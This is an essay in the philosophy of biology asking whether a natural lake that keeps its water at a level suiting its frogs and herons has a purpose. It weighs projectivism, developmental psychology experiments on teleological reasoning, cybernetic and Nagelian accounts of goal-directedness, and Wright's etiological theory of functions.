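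Okasha's case for taking projectivism seriously begins with the variety of things that biologists and philosophers have called goal-directed, including the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature, foraging, writing an article and the running of an engine. In each case something reliably reaches an end point despite disturbances. But knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Biologists also use the word "goal" far less than "function", which is surprising if goals are an important natural category. Perhaps we group these processes together only because they all remind us of what a conscious agent or a designer would do.

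Okasha accepts that some goals are real, since mental representations cause much of what people do and he sees no reason to deny this of all other animals. In his view, other processes, such as development, share something real with human action if they turn out to involve an inner state that represents their end point. Otherwise, we should accept that the category of goal-directed processes is our own projection. The lake fails this test whatever we learn about development, since nobody has suggested which part of it represents dry nests.

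Projectivists can still disagree about whether to keep talking about the lake's purpose. Okasha gives the example of evolutionary biologists who say that female rats kill malformed young because the mothers know the young won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Taken literally, this may well be false, but it leads to sensible questions about costs and survival, because natural selection has shaped rats' behaviour in ways that tend to favour their reproduction. In other cases such talk holds research back, as with a hunting spider that seemed to plan its detours but was following a simple visual rule. Talk of the lake's purpose would also hold research back, because nothing has shaped the sill to favour frogs. A hydrologist who began by asking what would be best for the frogs would mostly get wrong answers.

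Bennett took people's disappointment at the chameleon's single mechanism as a sign that they had discovered there was no goal. A projectivist can say instead that only their own reaction has changed, in that the chameleon no longer reminds them of an agent. Knowing what prompts people to see purposes, and whether anything in the world guides them when they do, would help us choose between these readings.

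### Children, scientists and a still pond

Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, asked 48 American schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates a question very like the lake case. They saw pictures of unfamiliar prehistoric animals and of natural objects from the places where the animals lived. One picture showed a pond that never had waves, and the question was why it was so still. Everyone heard the physical answer that no moving water ever ran into it. For some, the alternative was that such ponds were still so that they would never spill and lose all their water. For others, it was that they were still so that animals could cool off in them safely. These alternatives match the two goals one might give the lake, keeping its level and preserving its wildlife.

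Kelemen asked similar questions about pointy rocks, grainy sand and green stones. The table gives the percentage of times people chose a purpose, across all four objects. Guessing would produce 50 per cent.

| Group | Study 1, all purposes | Study 1, good for the object | Study 1, good for animals | Study 2, all purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grade (about 7) | 71 | 78 | 63 | 68 |
| Second grade (about 8) | 75 | 72 | 78 | 72 |
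| Fourth grade (about 10) | 57 | 44 | 69 | 44 |
| Undergraduates | 11 | 13 | 9 | 11 |

In the second study, another 64 people first heard a short account of how clouds form, with no mention of purposes. Kelemen then asked them to think like scientists, to rule out the possibility that the children had taken the task for a game. The fourth-graders chose fewer purposes than those in the first study, but the overall difference between the studies was not statistically significant. With only 16 people in each group, small differences between the ages are weak evidence, but the gap between the children and the undergraduates is too large to dismiss for that reason.

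Kelemen calls the children's tendency "promiscuous teleology". Children learn very early that people have goals and use objects to achieve them. When they lack a physical explanation, they may fall back on this knowledge and treat natural things as if somebody had made them for a purpose. They may do this only when an adult asks for an explanation, or the habit may go deeper, so that a child thinks a river is broken if it is too dirty for animals to drink from, like a refrigerator that no longer keeps things cold.

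In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) examined whether adults lose the habit of explaining nature by purpose or learn to suppress it. They asked physical scientists to judge explanations of natural events and gave one group only about three seconds for each. Physical scientists normally reject explanations by purpose, but they accepted more of them under time pressure. Humanities academics did the same in a follow-up study. According to The Psychologist, the humanities academics accepted fewer of these explanations than college students and no more than the scientists. It therefore seems that long education in any subject reduces the tendency and that scientific training doesn't reduce it further.

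A default that takes effort to override would explain the effect of hurrying. But three seconds is also little time to decide what "so that" means, and people may accept that trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe because they know that animals do breathe it. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe asked 800 people about objects with a new use, such as metal tubes that began as drinking straws and became wind chimes. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants agreed more that the original purpose explained the object's features (4.92, against 3.09 for the new purpose), but slightly more that the object was now for its new purpose (4.36, against 3.88 for the original). They answered the two questions differently even though they had time to think. A hurried scientist who agrees that trees make oxygen "so that" animals can breathe may therefore mean either that this purpose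 explains why trees make oxygen or that the oxygen is for animals to breathe.

### When adults accept a purpose

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, found that whether people accept a purpose as an explanation depends heavily on how the thing came to be as it is, which suggests that seeing purposes is not only a reflex. They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories, including one about Sally, who owns a park where tourists picnic in caves. In every version, her caves become larger, larger caves have better echoes, and tourists like the echoes. The students judged whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" was a good answer to why the caves are large.

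In one version, Sally enlarges the caves to improve the echoes, and across all stories of this type, 86 per cent of answers accepted the explanation. In another version, she enlarges them because she notices that tourists prefer large caves, without knowing why. The echoes still help cause the change, through the tourists, although nobody intends them to. Acceptance for this type was 50 per cent. In the last version, she enlarges the caves by accident while making them safer, and acceptance fell to 17 per cent. Whether the story was about a cave, an animal's body or a manufactured object made no reliable difference.

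A second experiment, with 32 students, helps explain the 50 per cent. In 81 per cent of their answers, the students correctly recognised that the change would probably not have happened without the useful effect, but they accepted the explanation by purpose in only 53 per cent. So most of those who doubted the explanation had understood the story. Lombrozo and Carey suspected that they doubted it because the process seemed too peculiar to this one case. When people read two similar stories beforehand, acceptance rose from 58 to 81 per cent. Repeating the accident stories produced no such rise. Acceptance reached 94 per cent for explanations of animals' features by natural selection, a familiar and general process that involves no intention.

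Lombrozo and Carey conclude that adults accept an explanation by purpose only when the useful effect helped to cause what it explains, and did so by a process general enough to fit a predictable pattern. They suggest that this is because people use explanations to predict and influence new cases, which is close to Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance. The lake meets neither condition, like the accident stories in their experiment. The position of the sill helped the frogs, but that benefit played no part in putting the sill there.

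### A different reading of the children's answers

Some psychologists doubt that the children were making a mistake. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin argue that a person who says clouds are for raining need not think that anybody designed them. She may be describing a relation between living things and their surroundings, from the point of view of an animal that needs rain. Their example is a pine tree and a jay. A forester might say that the pine grew from a seed and is not for anything. From the jay's point of view, though, the tree is for nesting in. The jay in turn eats insects that harm the tree and spreads its seeds.

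This reading deals with two puzzles about the design theory. The first is that infants readily tell animals from artefacts, so it would be strange for seven-year-olds to confuse them. The second is that Indigenous people who know far more about local ecology than most Western-educated adults also give answers that psychologists have classed as unwarranted. Menominee people in the United States, for instance, consider more than one point of view when they say, accurately, that porcupines may kill trees by stripping bark but help the forest by letting light reach its floor.

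Testing people in other cultures will not easily settle which reading is right. Rottman (2017) tested people in China, reasoning that a universal bias should appear in a society with very different religious and philosophical traditions. But if people everywhere chose the same answers, they might all be assuming a designer or all be thinking about ecology. Asking whether they accept several purposes for the same thing at once would be more useful, since ojalehto and colleagues expect this if people are thinking about relations.

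Their reading fits some of the pond answers better than others. A child who says the pond is still so that animals can cool off may well be thinking of the animals. The answer "so that it would never spill and lose all its water" is harder to explain from any animal's point of view, and the seven-year-olds liked purposes of that kind best.

"The lake is for the herons" can be true on the relational reading, where it means that herons can use the lake to live. The spill rule doesn't contradict that. But this reading makes ends as easy to attribute as mere teleology did, and it leaves open whether the lake does what it does in order to preserve its wildlife.

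### What the experiments can show about the lake

People see purposes everywhere, but that doesn't make the lake's purpose an illusion. They also see faces everywhere, including in clouds, and most of the faces they see are real. Kelemen's studies can't show that ponds have no purposes either, because she classed the purposive answers as scientifically inappropriate from the beginning. She based that classification on physics and geology, and the children's answers gave no further evidence for it.

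The feeling that the lake is looking after its animals is good evidence of a purpose only if people have such feelings much more often when there is a purpose than when there isn't. Kelemen's first study bears on whether they do. Eight-year-olds chose a purpose that benefited the thing itself 72 per cent of the time both for parts of animals' bodies and for rocks, ponds, sand and stones, so their choices were no guide to which kind of thing they were looking at. The undergraduates chose such purposes about six times as often for body parts (81 per cent) as for the non-living objects (13 per cent).

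This gives some support to both sides. If adults in a hurry drift back towards the children's answers, a walker's first impression of the lake is very weak evidence. But adults with time to think are quite selective, and the cave stories suggest that they are responding to facts about how a thing came to be the way it is. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that purposes are only an observer's reaction.

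Lombrozo and Carey studied what students accept, which cannot settle whether a purpose is real, because adults can be selective and still be wrong. But their results do make it harder to say that the lake has a purpose in the ordinary sense of the word. Anyone who says so has to explain how the lake differs from the caves that Sally enlarged by accident.

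## The view that the right causal organisation makes a purpose real

The students who read about Sally's caves cared how the caves had become large. A group of mid-twentieth-century philosophers and engineers thought such history was irrelevant. In their view, a thing has a goal because of how it works now, even if it came about by accident. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes their theory and repeats one of their examples, a weapon that pursues innocent people though its designers never intended it to.

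If this view is right, the lake could have a purpose even though its spill follows a short rule. Goal-directedness is itself a kind of mechanism, and engineers can write down the rules that a heat-seeking missile follows without showing that it has no target. Whether the lake has a purpose depends on whether it has the right kind of mechanism.

### Feedback

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave an early answer in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). They tied purpose to negative feedback, in which part of a machine's output returns to it as input and limits that output. A heater warms a room, the warm air reaches the thermostat, and the thermostat turns the heater off.

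The lake has a loop of this sort, because its level and its outflow affect each other. If the inflow is 1 m³/s and the water stands at 0.5 m, a shower that raises the level by 10 cm increases the outflow from 1 to 1.2 m³/s. The level then starts to fall at about 1.7 cm a day, and the outflow decreases as the level falls.

This is poor regulation, since doubling the inflow eventually doubles the depth over the sill. But an engine with a mechanical governor also runs a little slower under a heavy load, and we still call it regulated. If the sill were ten times as long, so that k was 20, doubling the inflow from 1 to 2 m³/s would raise the level by only 5 cm. It would be odd if whether the lake had a purpose depended on the length of its sill.

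On a stricter idea of feedback, it is clearer that the lake has a loop but no controller. Tugby, in *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of goals, says that feedback systems have something resembling a sensor, and he thinks pendulums are obviously not feedback mechanisms. Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, takes a related suggestion from Donald MacKay, who wrote in 1964 that the input to a control system shapes the output without supplying all of its energy. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends very slightly and switches on a furnace. In the lake, the height of the water would have to be the signal, but it also does all the pushing.

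### Plasticity and persistence

Other writers looked for signs of a goal in the behaviour itself. The two main signs, as Tugby defines them, are plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. A hunting falcon shows both when it heads for its prey from wherever it is and changes its flight if the prey moves or a tree gets in the way.

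The American philosopher Ernest Nagel turned these signs into a more exact test in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He starts with a state G, the possible goal, and the parts of the system that affect whether it is in G. A "primary variation" is a change in one of these parts that would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" towards G if the other parts then change in a way that keeps it in G or moves it back towards G. The same test can apply to changes in the surroundings.

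Let G be a level between 0.3 and 1.2 m. The lake is at 0.5 m when the inflow doubles from 1 to 2 m³/s. If the outflow stayed at 1 m³/s, the lake would rise 8.6 cm a day and pass 1.2 m after about eight days. But the outflow grows as the water rises, so the level stops rising at 1 m. The lake is therefore persistent over this range of inflows. It is also plastic, because it approaches the same level from above and from below, though always by the same route, over the sill. R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher who also worked on this theory, required only that a system reach its goal in more than one set of conditions, which the lake easily does.

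Nagel and Braithwaite held that systems can have these properties to different degrees. For Nagel, the degree depends on how wide a range of variations the system can compensate for. The lake compensates only for steady inflows from 0.6 to 2.4 m³/s, so it is a modest example.

A lake can keep returning to a range of levels without keeping its animals alive, even when someone has chosen the range with the animals in mind. Suppose that the inflow is 2 m³/s, the level is 1 m, and a storm adds 300,000 cubic metres. The water rises to 1.3 m and takes a little over two days to fall below 1.2 m again. The level has recovered, but by then the nests have been under water for two days and the eggs have died.

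### Nagel's independence condition

A pendulum also returns to its lowest point from many starting positions and after many disturbances. To exclude it, Nagel required the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within limits, any value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others.

Without some qualification, this would exclude every working regulator, since a regulator exists to tie one variable to another. Nagel later made an exception for ties that the regulation itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, which has two weighted arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. A removable linkage, not a law of nature, ties the engine's speed to the spread of the arms, so any speed can occur with any spread when the governor is disconnected.

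In the lake, the level and the outflow do the compensating. They fail the test because the level determines the outflow. When the water stands at 0.8 m, the outflow can only be 1.6 m³/s. Nobody can disconnect the two the way a mechanic can disconnect a governor, because the weight of the water above the sill drives the water across it.

The level and the inflow, by contrast, are independent at any moment. During the two-day flood, the inflow stayed at 3 m³/s while the level rose from 0.5 to 0.79 m. But the inflow is the disturbance, so its independence from the level is not evidence of how the lake compensates.

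A small change to the lake reverses this verdict. Suppose that the water leaves through a gap under a slab of rock, and that an old flood wedged a floating log against the slab, so that the log lifts the slab as the water rises. If the shapes happen to be right, the outflow is still 2 m³/s for every metre of water. Without the log, the gap could be any size at any water level. This lake therefore passes Nagel's test, which the lake with the sill fails, although a hydrologist with flow gauges could not tell the two apart. Bennett would treat them alike, because the same short rule covers both.

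Nagel's followers could welcome this result, since they hold that a goal depends on how a thing is put together. But it is hard to believe that a driftwood log could give a lake a purpose. Even if it did, the purpose would be to keep the water at a certain level, and the log would lift the slab in the same way if no birds had ever nested there.

### The equilibrium problem

Bedau argues that no condition of this kind will solve the equilibrium problem. Some systems that return to a steady state do have goals. For instance, a mammal's kidneys and muscles keep its blood at about 90 per cent water. But a pendulum slowed by friction and a marble in a bowl are also plastic and persistent, and nobody would think either has a goal.

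One response is to accept that pendulums and marbles have goals. Nagel saw that the term would then apply to nearly every process and so distinguish very little. Bedau adds that this response would give faulty systems the wrong goals. A thermostat stuck at 30 degrees would have the goal of keeping the room at 30 degrees, and we could no longer say it was failing to do its job.

Another response is that a steady state counts as a goal only if people take an interest in it. But then goals could not have existed before people did, and undiscovered species would have none. Bedau also points out that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. Likewise, a warden who cares about the lake doesn't give it a goal.

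The remaining option is to look for a better condition, guided by the thought that pendulums are too simple to have goals. Bedau responds mostly by devising more complicated pendulum examples.

Requiring a system to have at least two independent variables doesn't rule out systems without goals. An ideal pendulum doesn't meet the requirement, because only gravity affects its motion. But a pendulum does meet it if the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, or if the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon that drifts up and down, and it still has no goal. Most real pendulums are like this to some extent. The lake also meets the requirement, since its inflow and its level are independent.

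We might instead require two independent restoring forces, to match the kidneys, which remove water from the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. Bedau puts a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but the pendulum still has no goal. A real lake with sloping shores would also meet this requirement, because its surface widens as the water rises, so more water evaporates.

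A condition that the mechanisms must be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet act independently. But it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the water in the blood.

Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing forces has the same fault. It excludes every pendulum, but also every well-functioning regulator, since regulators work by matching the restoring forces to the disturbing ones. This is why Nagel made an exception for dependence that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that, with this exception, the marble in the bowl is no longer excluded. If someone shatters the bowl, the disturbing and restoring forces no longer balance, so the system's structure linked them, as in the governor.

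Nagel has a better answer to this objection than to the others, which is to require that both variables still exist after they are disconnected. After a mechanic disconnects the governor, the engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, so we can check that the two vary independently. After the bowl breaks, there is no restoring force on the marble left to compare with anything. Blasting away the sill would likewise leave no flow over it to compare with the lake's level. The requirement therefore excludes the marble and the ordinary lake, but it still includes the lake with the log, so it doesn't rescue the theory.

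Bedau last considers the proposal that the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. He hangs a pendulum from a balloon by a rubber band, places an electromagnet below it, and powers the magnet from a distant waterfall. He then links the temperature of the chamber, and so the length of the band, to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connections are now very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

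If complexity is taken to be sufficient for having a goal, this is a problem for Bennett as well as for Nagel. It doesn't show that a simple system can have a goal, because complexity could still be necessary. Bedau concludes that pendulums lack a suitable role for value, and Nagel's theory has no requirement of that sort.

### Goals that a system never reaches

The theory also has trouble with things that have goals but fail to reach them. Tugby borrows an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole but nothing emerges. The cat never reaches its goal, let alone by several routes. We also can't tell from its crouching alone whether it is after a mouse or a bird.

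One reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but statements about what would have happened don't always match the goal. In *Teleology*, Tugby describes a dog that paws at the door of a cave because it wants to get out. When the door opens, the dog feels the freezing air on its nose and decides to stay. We could say that the dog would have left if its goal had not changed, but that uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is.

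The same difficulty arises with the lake in a drought. When the level sinks to 0.2 m, we could say that the lake has failed to preserve its wildlife, or that it has succeeded in reaching the level that fits an inflow of 0.4 m³/s. With more inflow the level would have suited the frogs, but that does not make the frogs' survival the goal and everything else a side effect.

Some supporters of the theory add that the system must contain a representation of its goal. Fred Adams proposed in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the thermostat's goal. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. The lake is an even weaker candidate, since no part of it singles out the range from 0.3 to 1.2 m.

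### More generous accounts

Tugby's solution is to treat a goal as a real property that a system already has, like salt's power to dissolve. Salt has this power even if it never gets wet, and a system can likewise have a goal it never reaches. He thinks that all powers are directed towards some outcome, but that only those of fairly complex, adaptable systems amount to goals. He would set this standard low. He wonders why a ball in a bowl shouldn't count as slightly goal-directed, and suggests that the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system.

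On Tugby's account, a part of a goal-directed system may have only a function, which is whatever it contributes to the system's goal. The lake is part of the water cycle, so if the cycle has a goal, the lake may have the function of storing water and passing it on. To show that the lake's function is to preserve the frogs, someone would have to show that the water cycle's goal is to keep animals alive. But evaporation goes on just as well over a sea with nothing living in it.

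McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, are equally generous in attributing purpose, but for a different reason. In their "field theory", something larger surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it. A ship's sound guides a homing torpedo, and the Milky Way guides a dung beetle as it rolls its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile. Because the field is present wherever the torpedo or beetle goes, it can bring either back on course after a mistake, which accounts for persistence. It also accounts for plasticity, since the journey can begin anywhere in the field.

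They accept that a ball in a bowl has a goal, but only to a very low degree. The degree depends partly on how many levels a system has, with smaller things nested within larger ones, and partly on how many such hierarchies run side by side. The ball is a single solid object in a gravitational field. The beetle has nested systems for steering, and others for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and controlling its growth. A hurricane also counts as goal-directed, because a mass of warm, moist air sustains it and it rebuilds itself after disturbances.

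Field theory would presumably treat the lake much like the ball. Gravity surrounds the water and guides it, so under the theory the lake has a faint goal. But gravity guides the water downhill, and no field extends from the nests to the sill. The theory therefore gives far more support for a goal of settling at some level than for a goal of preserving wildlife.

The field may also contribute little in such simple cases. McShea and Babcock say that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind. Yet the thrown ball is in the same gravitational field as the ball in the bowl. They behave differently because only one is in a bowl, just as a lake differs from a flood running off a hillside because the lake has a sill to hold the water back.

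### Actions that can go wrong

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) begins with living things and asks what makes their activities goal-directed. Correctness is central to its account. A blood clot, for example, has to form at the right time, in the right place and at the right size, and it can go wrong in each of these ways.

They also observe that what an action is for is often not what starts or stops it. Platelets begin a clot in response to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that blood touches when a vessel is damaged. They cannot detect the injury itself. We stop eating partly because the stomach has stretched, hours before much of the food has reached the tissues that need it. Hill and colleagues call these stand-ins "markers". Responding to markers makes mistakes possible, as when platelets form a clot on a fatty plaque in an unwounded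 artery.

The height of the water is associated with danger to the nests, but that is not enough to make it a marker of danger. Hill and colleagues define markers only for things towards which behaviour is already goal-directed, so we would have to know that the lake had a goal before we could say that it used a marker.

They also stress that markers are arbitrary. A different sequence of amino acids would work equally well if it started clotting just as reliably. The height of the lake's water, by contrast, physically drives the spill, so no other signal could replace it. This comes close to Nagel's point about the governor. The receptor on the platelet connects the sequence to the clot, much as the linkage connects the engine to the arms, and the lake has no such connecting part.

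### Fixed and flexible responses

Winning draws a distinction that is less favourable to simple regulators. "Closed-ended" control has a fixed relation between inputs and outputs. An "open-ended" controller can select whatever means suits the circumstances, and selects it because it is suitable. Winning uses the distinction to decide which explanations count as mechanistic, and concludes that they may include only closed-ended control. The distinction can also help us compare systems.

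Winning's main example is the bacterium *E. coli*, whose sensitivity to a chemical roughly follows Weber's law, falling in inverse proportion to the background concentration. He imagines researchers who have found the group of proteins responsible but don't know how it works. They could say that the group adjusts sensitivity according to Weber's law, or that it does whatever is best for the bacterium. The second description may predict the same adjustments, but it implies that a few proteins have something like practical wisdom.

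The lake has only a fixed relation of 2 m³/s for each metre of water. A thermostat's response is also fixed, so this standard is much stricter than Nagel's.

A foraging animal appears to have open-ended control, since it may dig, climb or wait, depending on which is likely to get it food. But if physics determines what the animal does, a large enough table could list its response to every possible input, so its control might be closed-ended after all. Winning would have to reply that the control is still open-ended if an action's suitability helps to explain why the animal performs it. That reply raises Bennett's question again, of whether the goal explains anything that the mechanisms don't.

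The philosopher Denis Walsh argues in "Mechanism and Purpose" (2012) that goals can explain means. He draws on a common account of causal explanation, in which one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. Walsh argues that means depend on goals in a similar way. On his view, a system has a goal if it would use other means when circumstances called for them, and would have used different means if its goal had been different. This requires no influence from the future, because the mechanisms still do all the causing.

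### Swapping the wildlife

Walsh's requirement explains why it matters that the lake would spill exactly as before if birds that need deeper water replaced the present ones. An example shows how much the lake's behaviour would have to change. Suppose that a steady inflow of 1.5 m³/s keeps the water at 0.75 m, well within the range that the present animals need. Suppose also that species that need between 1.5 and 2 m of water replace them all, and nothing else changes.

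If the lake acted to preserve its wildlife, it would have to hold water back. It would need to gain at least 750,000 cubic metres, which would take almost six days even with no outflow. It would then have to release only 1.5 m³/s at a depth of 1.5 m, half what the sill allows at that depth. In fact, the level stays at 0.75 m and the outflow at 1.5 m³/s. The new animals leave or die unless the inflow happens to rise to between 3 and 4 m³/s.

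Animals can pass a test of this kind. In 1936, Curt Richter reported that rats drank much more salt solution after he removed their adrenal glands. The operation makes the body lose salt, so the rats drank more of the solution when their need for salt increased.

The test can seem too demanding unless we are careful about which goal we are testing. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at 20 degrees after the family moves out and people who prefer 25 move in. It doesn't have the goal of making the occupants comfortable, because their comfort has no effect on it until one of them turns the dial, but it may still have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. Similarly, the swap shows that the lake's behaviour doesn't depend on the survival of the wildlife, though the lake may still have the goal of returning to a steady level.

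Blood clotting is a harder case. A person with fatty plaques would be better off if platelets ignored the collagen in them, but platelets form clots there anyway. If the test requires clotting to vary with what is good for the particular person, clotting fails. Anyone who still thinks that clots form in order to stop bleeding will probably appeal to the ancestors who survived because their blood clotted. The lake has no such ancestors, so this would distinguish the two cases, but it gives up the idea that present organisation is enough.

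In every row of the table except the last, the lake's assumed goal is to keep a steady level. In the last row, its assumed goal is the survival of its wildlife, and the thermostat's is the comfort of the people in the room. The thermostat includes its heater throughout.

| Condition | Damped pendulum | Lake | Thermostat | Foraging animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with a separate sensor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
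| Plasticity | Yes | Yes, by one route | Yes, by one route | Yes, by many routes |
| Persistence | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Nagel's independence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of goal-directedness in field theory | Very low | Very low | Low | High |
| Open-ended control | No | No | No | Apparently |
| Means vary with the goal | No | No | Only if someone turns the dial | Yes, for at least some needs |

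## The view that the benefit must explain the behaviour

Any test for purpose based on complexity must allow for luck. A lake could happen to have a glacier above it and a shingle beach at its outlet. In a hot, dry summer the glacier would melt faster, so the lake would gain water when there was little rain. In a long drought the current through the outlet would become too weak to carry shingle away, and the waves would build a bar that held the water in. If the lake also had the ice cover and acid-neutralising rock that many real lakes have, its animals would survive almost any weather.

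No single mechanism accounts for all the events that protect the lake's animals, but none of these events happens because it helps the animals survive. The glacier above the lake would melt just as fast if nothing lived in the water.

The lake is a counterexample to Bennett's unity condition as a sufficient test only if we drop his requirement that the system act *because* it registers that the act will bring about the goal. Bennett admits that his 1976 account did not rule out luck of this kind. In 1993 he wrote that its generalisations "might, for all I said to the contrary, have been accidental".

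An accidental generalisation is no use for prediction. Suppose that the wildlife of every lake faces ten independent kinds of danger, and that for each kind there is an even chance that the lake's physics happens to help. One lake in 1,024 will have a perfect record, so a million lakes will include nearly a thousand of these, any one of which would impress a visitor. But when an eleventh kind of danger arrives, about half of them will fail to protect their wildlife from it.

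An animal that has got food by running, swimming and climbing is more likely to dig for it when it has to, and Bennett gives two possible reasons. Its ancestors may have tried out many mechanisms and passed on those that got food. Or it may be able to learn, and so have found methods that work but that we have never seen it use. Either way, it has these methods because they get food.

### Wright's formula

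Larry Wright had made this "because" the centre of his theory in the 1970s. Koons (1998) attributes the same formula to Wright and to Charles Taylor. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of a result G if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Wright gave a parallel formula for functions, in which a thing is there because of what it does. Philosophers call such accounts etiological, from the Greek word for a cause, because they explain a behaviour or thing by how it came about. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, reviewed the twenty years since Wright's article and found that much of the later work had in effect refined Wright's idea, including work by people who denied doing so.

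A result can explain the behaviour that leads to it without the future causing the past. With design, the behaviour occurs because somebody foresaw the result. A woman who exercises for her health is moved by her present thought of being healthy, even if she falls ill next week. With natural selection, earlier results of the same kind explain the behaviour. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, describes this as a cycle in which a thing does something and, as a consequence, it or others of its kind are there to do it again.

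Some ancestors of today's beavers, for example, had an inherited tendency to pile up sticks where water was escaping. This made their ponds deeper, and the deeper water covered the entrances to their lodges and kept wolves out. These beavers left more young, which inherited the tendency. A beaver alive today piles up sticks because of the way its brain developed, and its brain developed that way because piling up sticks deepened ponds in the past. The depth its own pond will reach next month doesn't have to cause anything.

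### Three lakes with the same water

Three hypothetical lakes have the same size, shape and inflow. A natural sill holds back the first, a warden's sluice the second and a beaver dam the third. Each outlet releases 2 m³/s for every metre of water above it, so the three lakes always have the same water level. The beaver dam is idealised, since real ones leak and sag. The water in all three follows the same rule, and the same kinds of frogs and herons benefit.

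The first lake's sill is where it is because the rock there was hard. Its effect on the nests had no part in putting it there, so the lake's spill serves nobody's purpose. If a warden had considered dynamiting the sill but left it alone because it suited the birds, it would still be there partly because it keeps the nests dry. The sill would then have a use in the warden's plan, even though the rock and the water would be exactly the same.

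The sluice serves the warden's purpose of looking after the birds. If a miller bought the sluice and kept it at the same height to drive a wheel, it would serve the miller's purpose instead, and the birds would benefit only by luck. Dennett gives a similar example of a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, accepting a balboa is a mistake, but after the machine moves to a bar in Panama, accepting a quarter is the mistake, because the owners want something different. Bennett objects that this is a poor model for animals, because what a machine's owners want can change at any time, whereas the facts about an animal's evolution can't change during its life.

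In a sense, the beaver dam does preserve wildlife on purpose, since beavers are wildlife and the dam is there because dams like it protected beavers. Housing herons did not help beavers leave more young, so the herons' benefit is a side effect, even if herons gain more from the pond than any other animal. The beneficiary can be even less obvious. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru considers a parasite that alters the behaviour of infected mice because the altered behaviour spreads the parasite. The function of the behaviour is to propagate the parasite, even though it occurs in the mouse.

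The purpose does not belong to the lake in any of these cases. They differ in what happens after the outlet is damaged. If a flood lowers all three outlets by 20 cm, the first lake stays 20 cm lower permanently, the warden adds a board, and the beavers patch the dam.

We can also use history to tell when something has failed. A sluice that jams open in a drought is not doing its job, but a sill that lets out too much water in the same drought has not malfunctioned. History therefore helps with goals that a system never reaches, which accounts based on present organisation struggle to handle. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, considers it important that a device may be unable to perform its function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but we can still explain why there are sperm by saying that earlier ones did.

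### Things that keep themselves going

Wright's formula assigns functions in some strange cases. Garson describes one from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose leaks poisonous gas and every scientist who comes to fix it passes out. The leak is still there because it knocks out the scientists, but it would be odd to say that knocking them out is what the leak is for. In an example of Bedau's, a stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there.

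At the Plitvice lakes in Croatia, water full of dissolved limestone spills over natural rims. As the water breaks up, it loses carbon dioxide and leaves limestone behind, which builds up the rim. The rim makes the water spill this way, and it is there because it does so. By Wright's formula, the rim appears to have a function, although no one put it there and it would grow in much the same way if no bird had ever nested nearby.

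Many philosophers respond by requiring natural selection. This excludes both the leak that knocks out a scientist and the limestone rim, because neither leaks nor rims reproduce. Capraru thinks that this requirement excludes too much. On his account, a thing has a purpose only if it was produced by something, such as an animal, that adjusts its behaviour to reach certain states, and only if it exists because earlier things of its kind helped their producers reach theirs. The beaver dam meets these conditions, but the limestone rim does not. Capraru accepts that a whole ecosystem may adjust itself and return to a certain state, but he denies that this alone gives it a purpose.

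### Results that are good for something

Bedau thinks that a pendulum or a marble in a bowl has no goal because its behaviour has no value. He supports this with two cases in which the marble's behaviour does have value. In one, an animal has an organ like a marble in a bowl, and keeps its balance by keeping the marble at the bottom. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on a table to find out whether the table is steady. The marble still rolls in the same way, but it is now part of a system with a goal, and its movements are good for the animal or useful to the people. Putting the bowl inside a larger and more complicated system would not have been enough, since a solar system is large and complicated and has no goals.

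In Bedau's sense, "X is good for Y" means that Y has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else thinks of Y, and that X promotes them. Water is good for a plant, even though the plant takes no interest in it. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

A lake can't be better or worse off, but its frogs can, and the spill is good for them. So the lake meets the requirement if its behaviour only has to benefit something. The pinned stick would meet it too if a trout sheltered behind it. The backwash that holds the stick in place would be good for the trout, but it would hold the stick just as firmly in a stream without fish. Bedau's "Where's the Good in Teleology?" (1992) therefore distinguishes a good result that merely comes with the explanation from one whose being good is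 part of the explanation. The stricter requirement is that the behaviour must occur because its result is good. The stick, the limestone rim and the sill all fail the stricter requirement.

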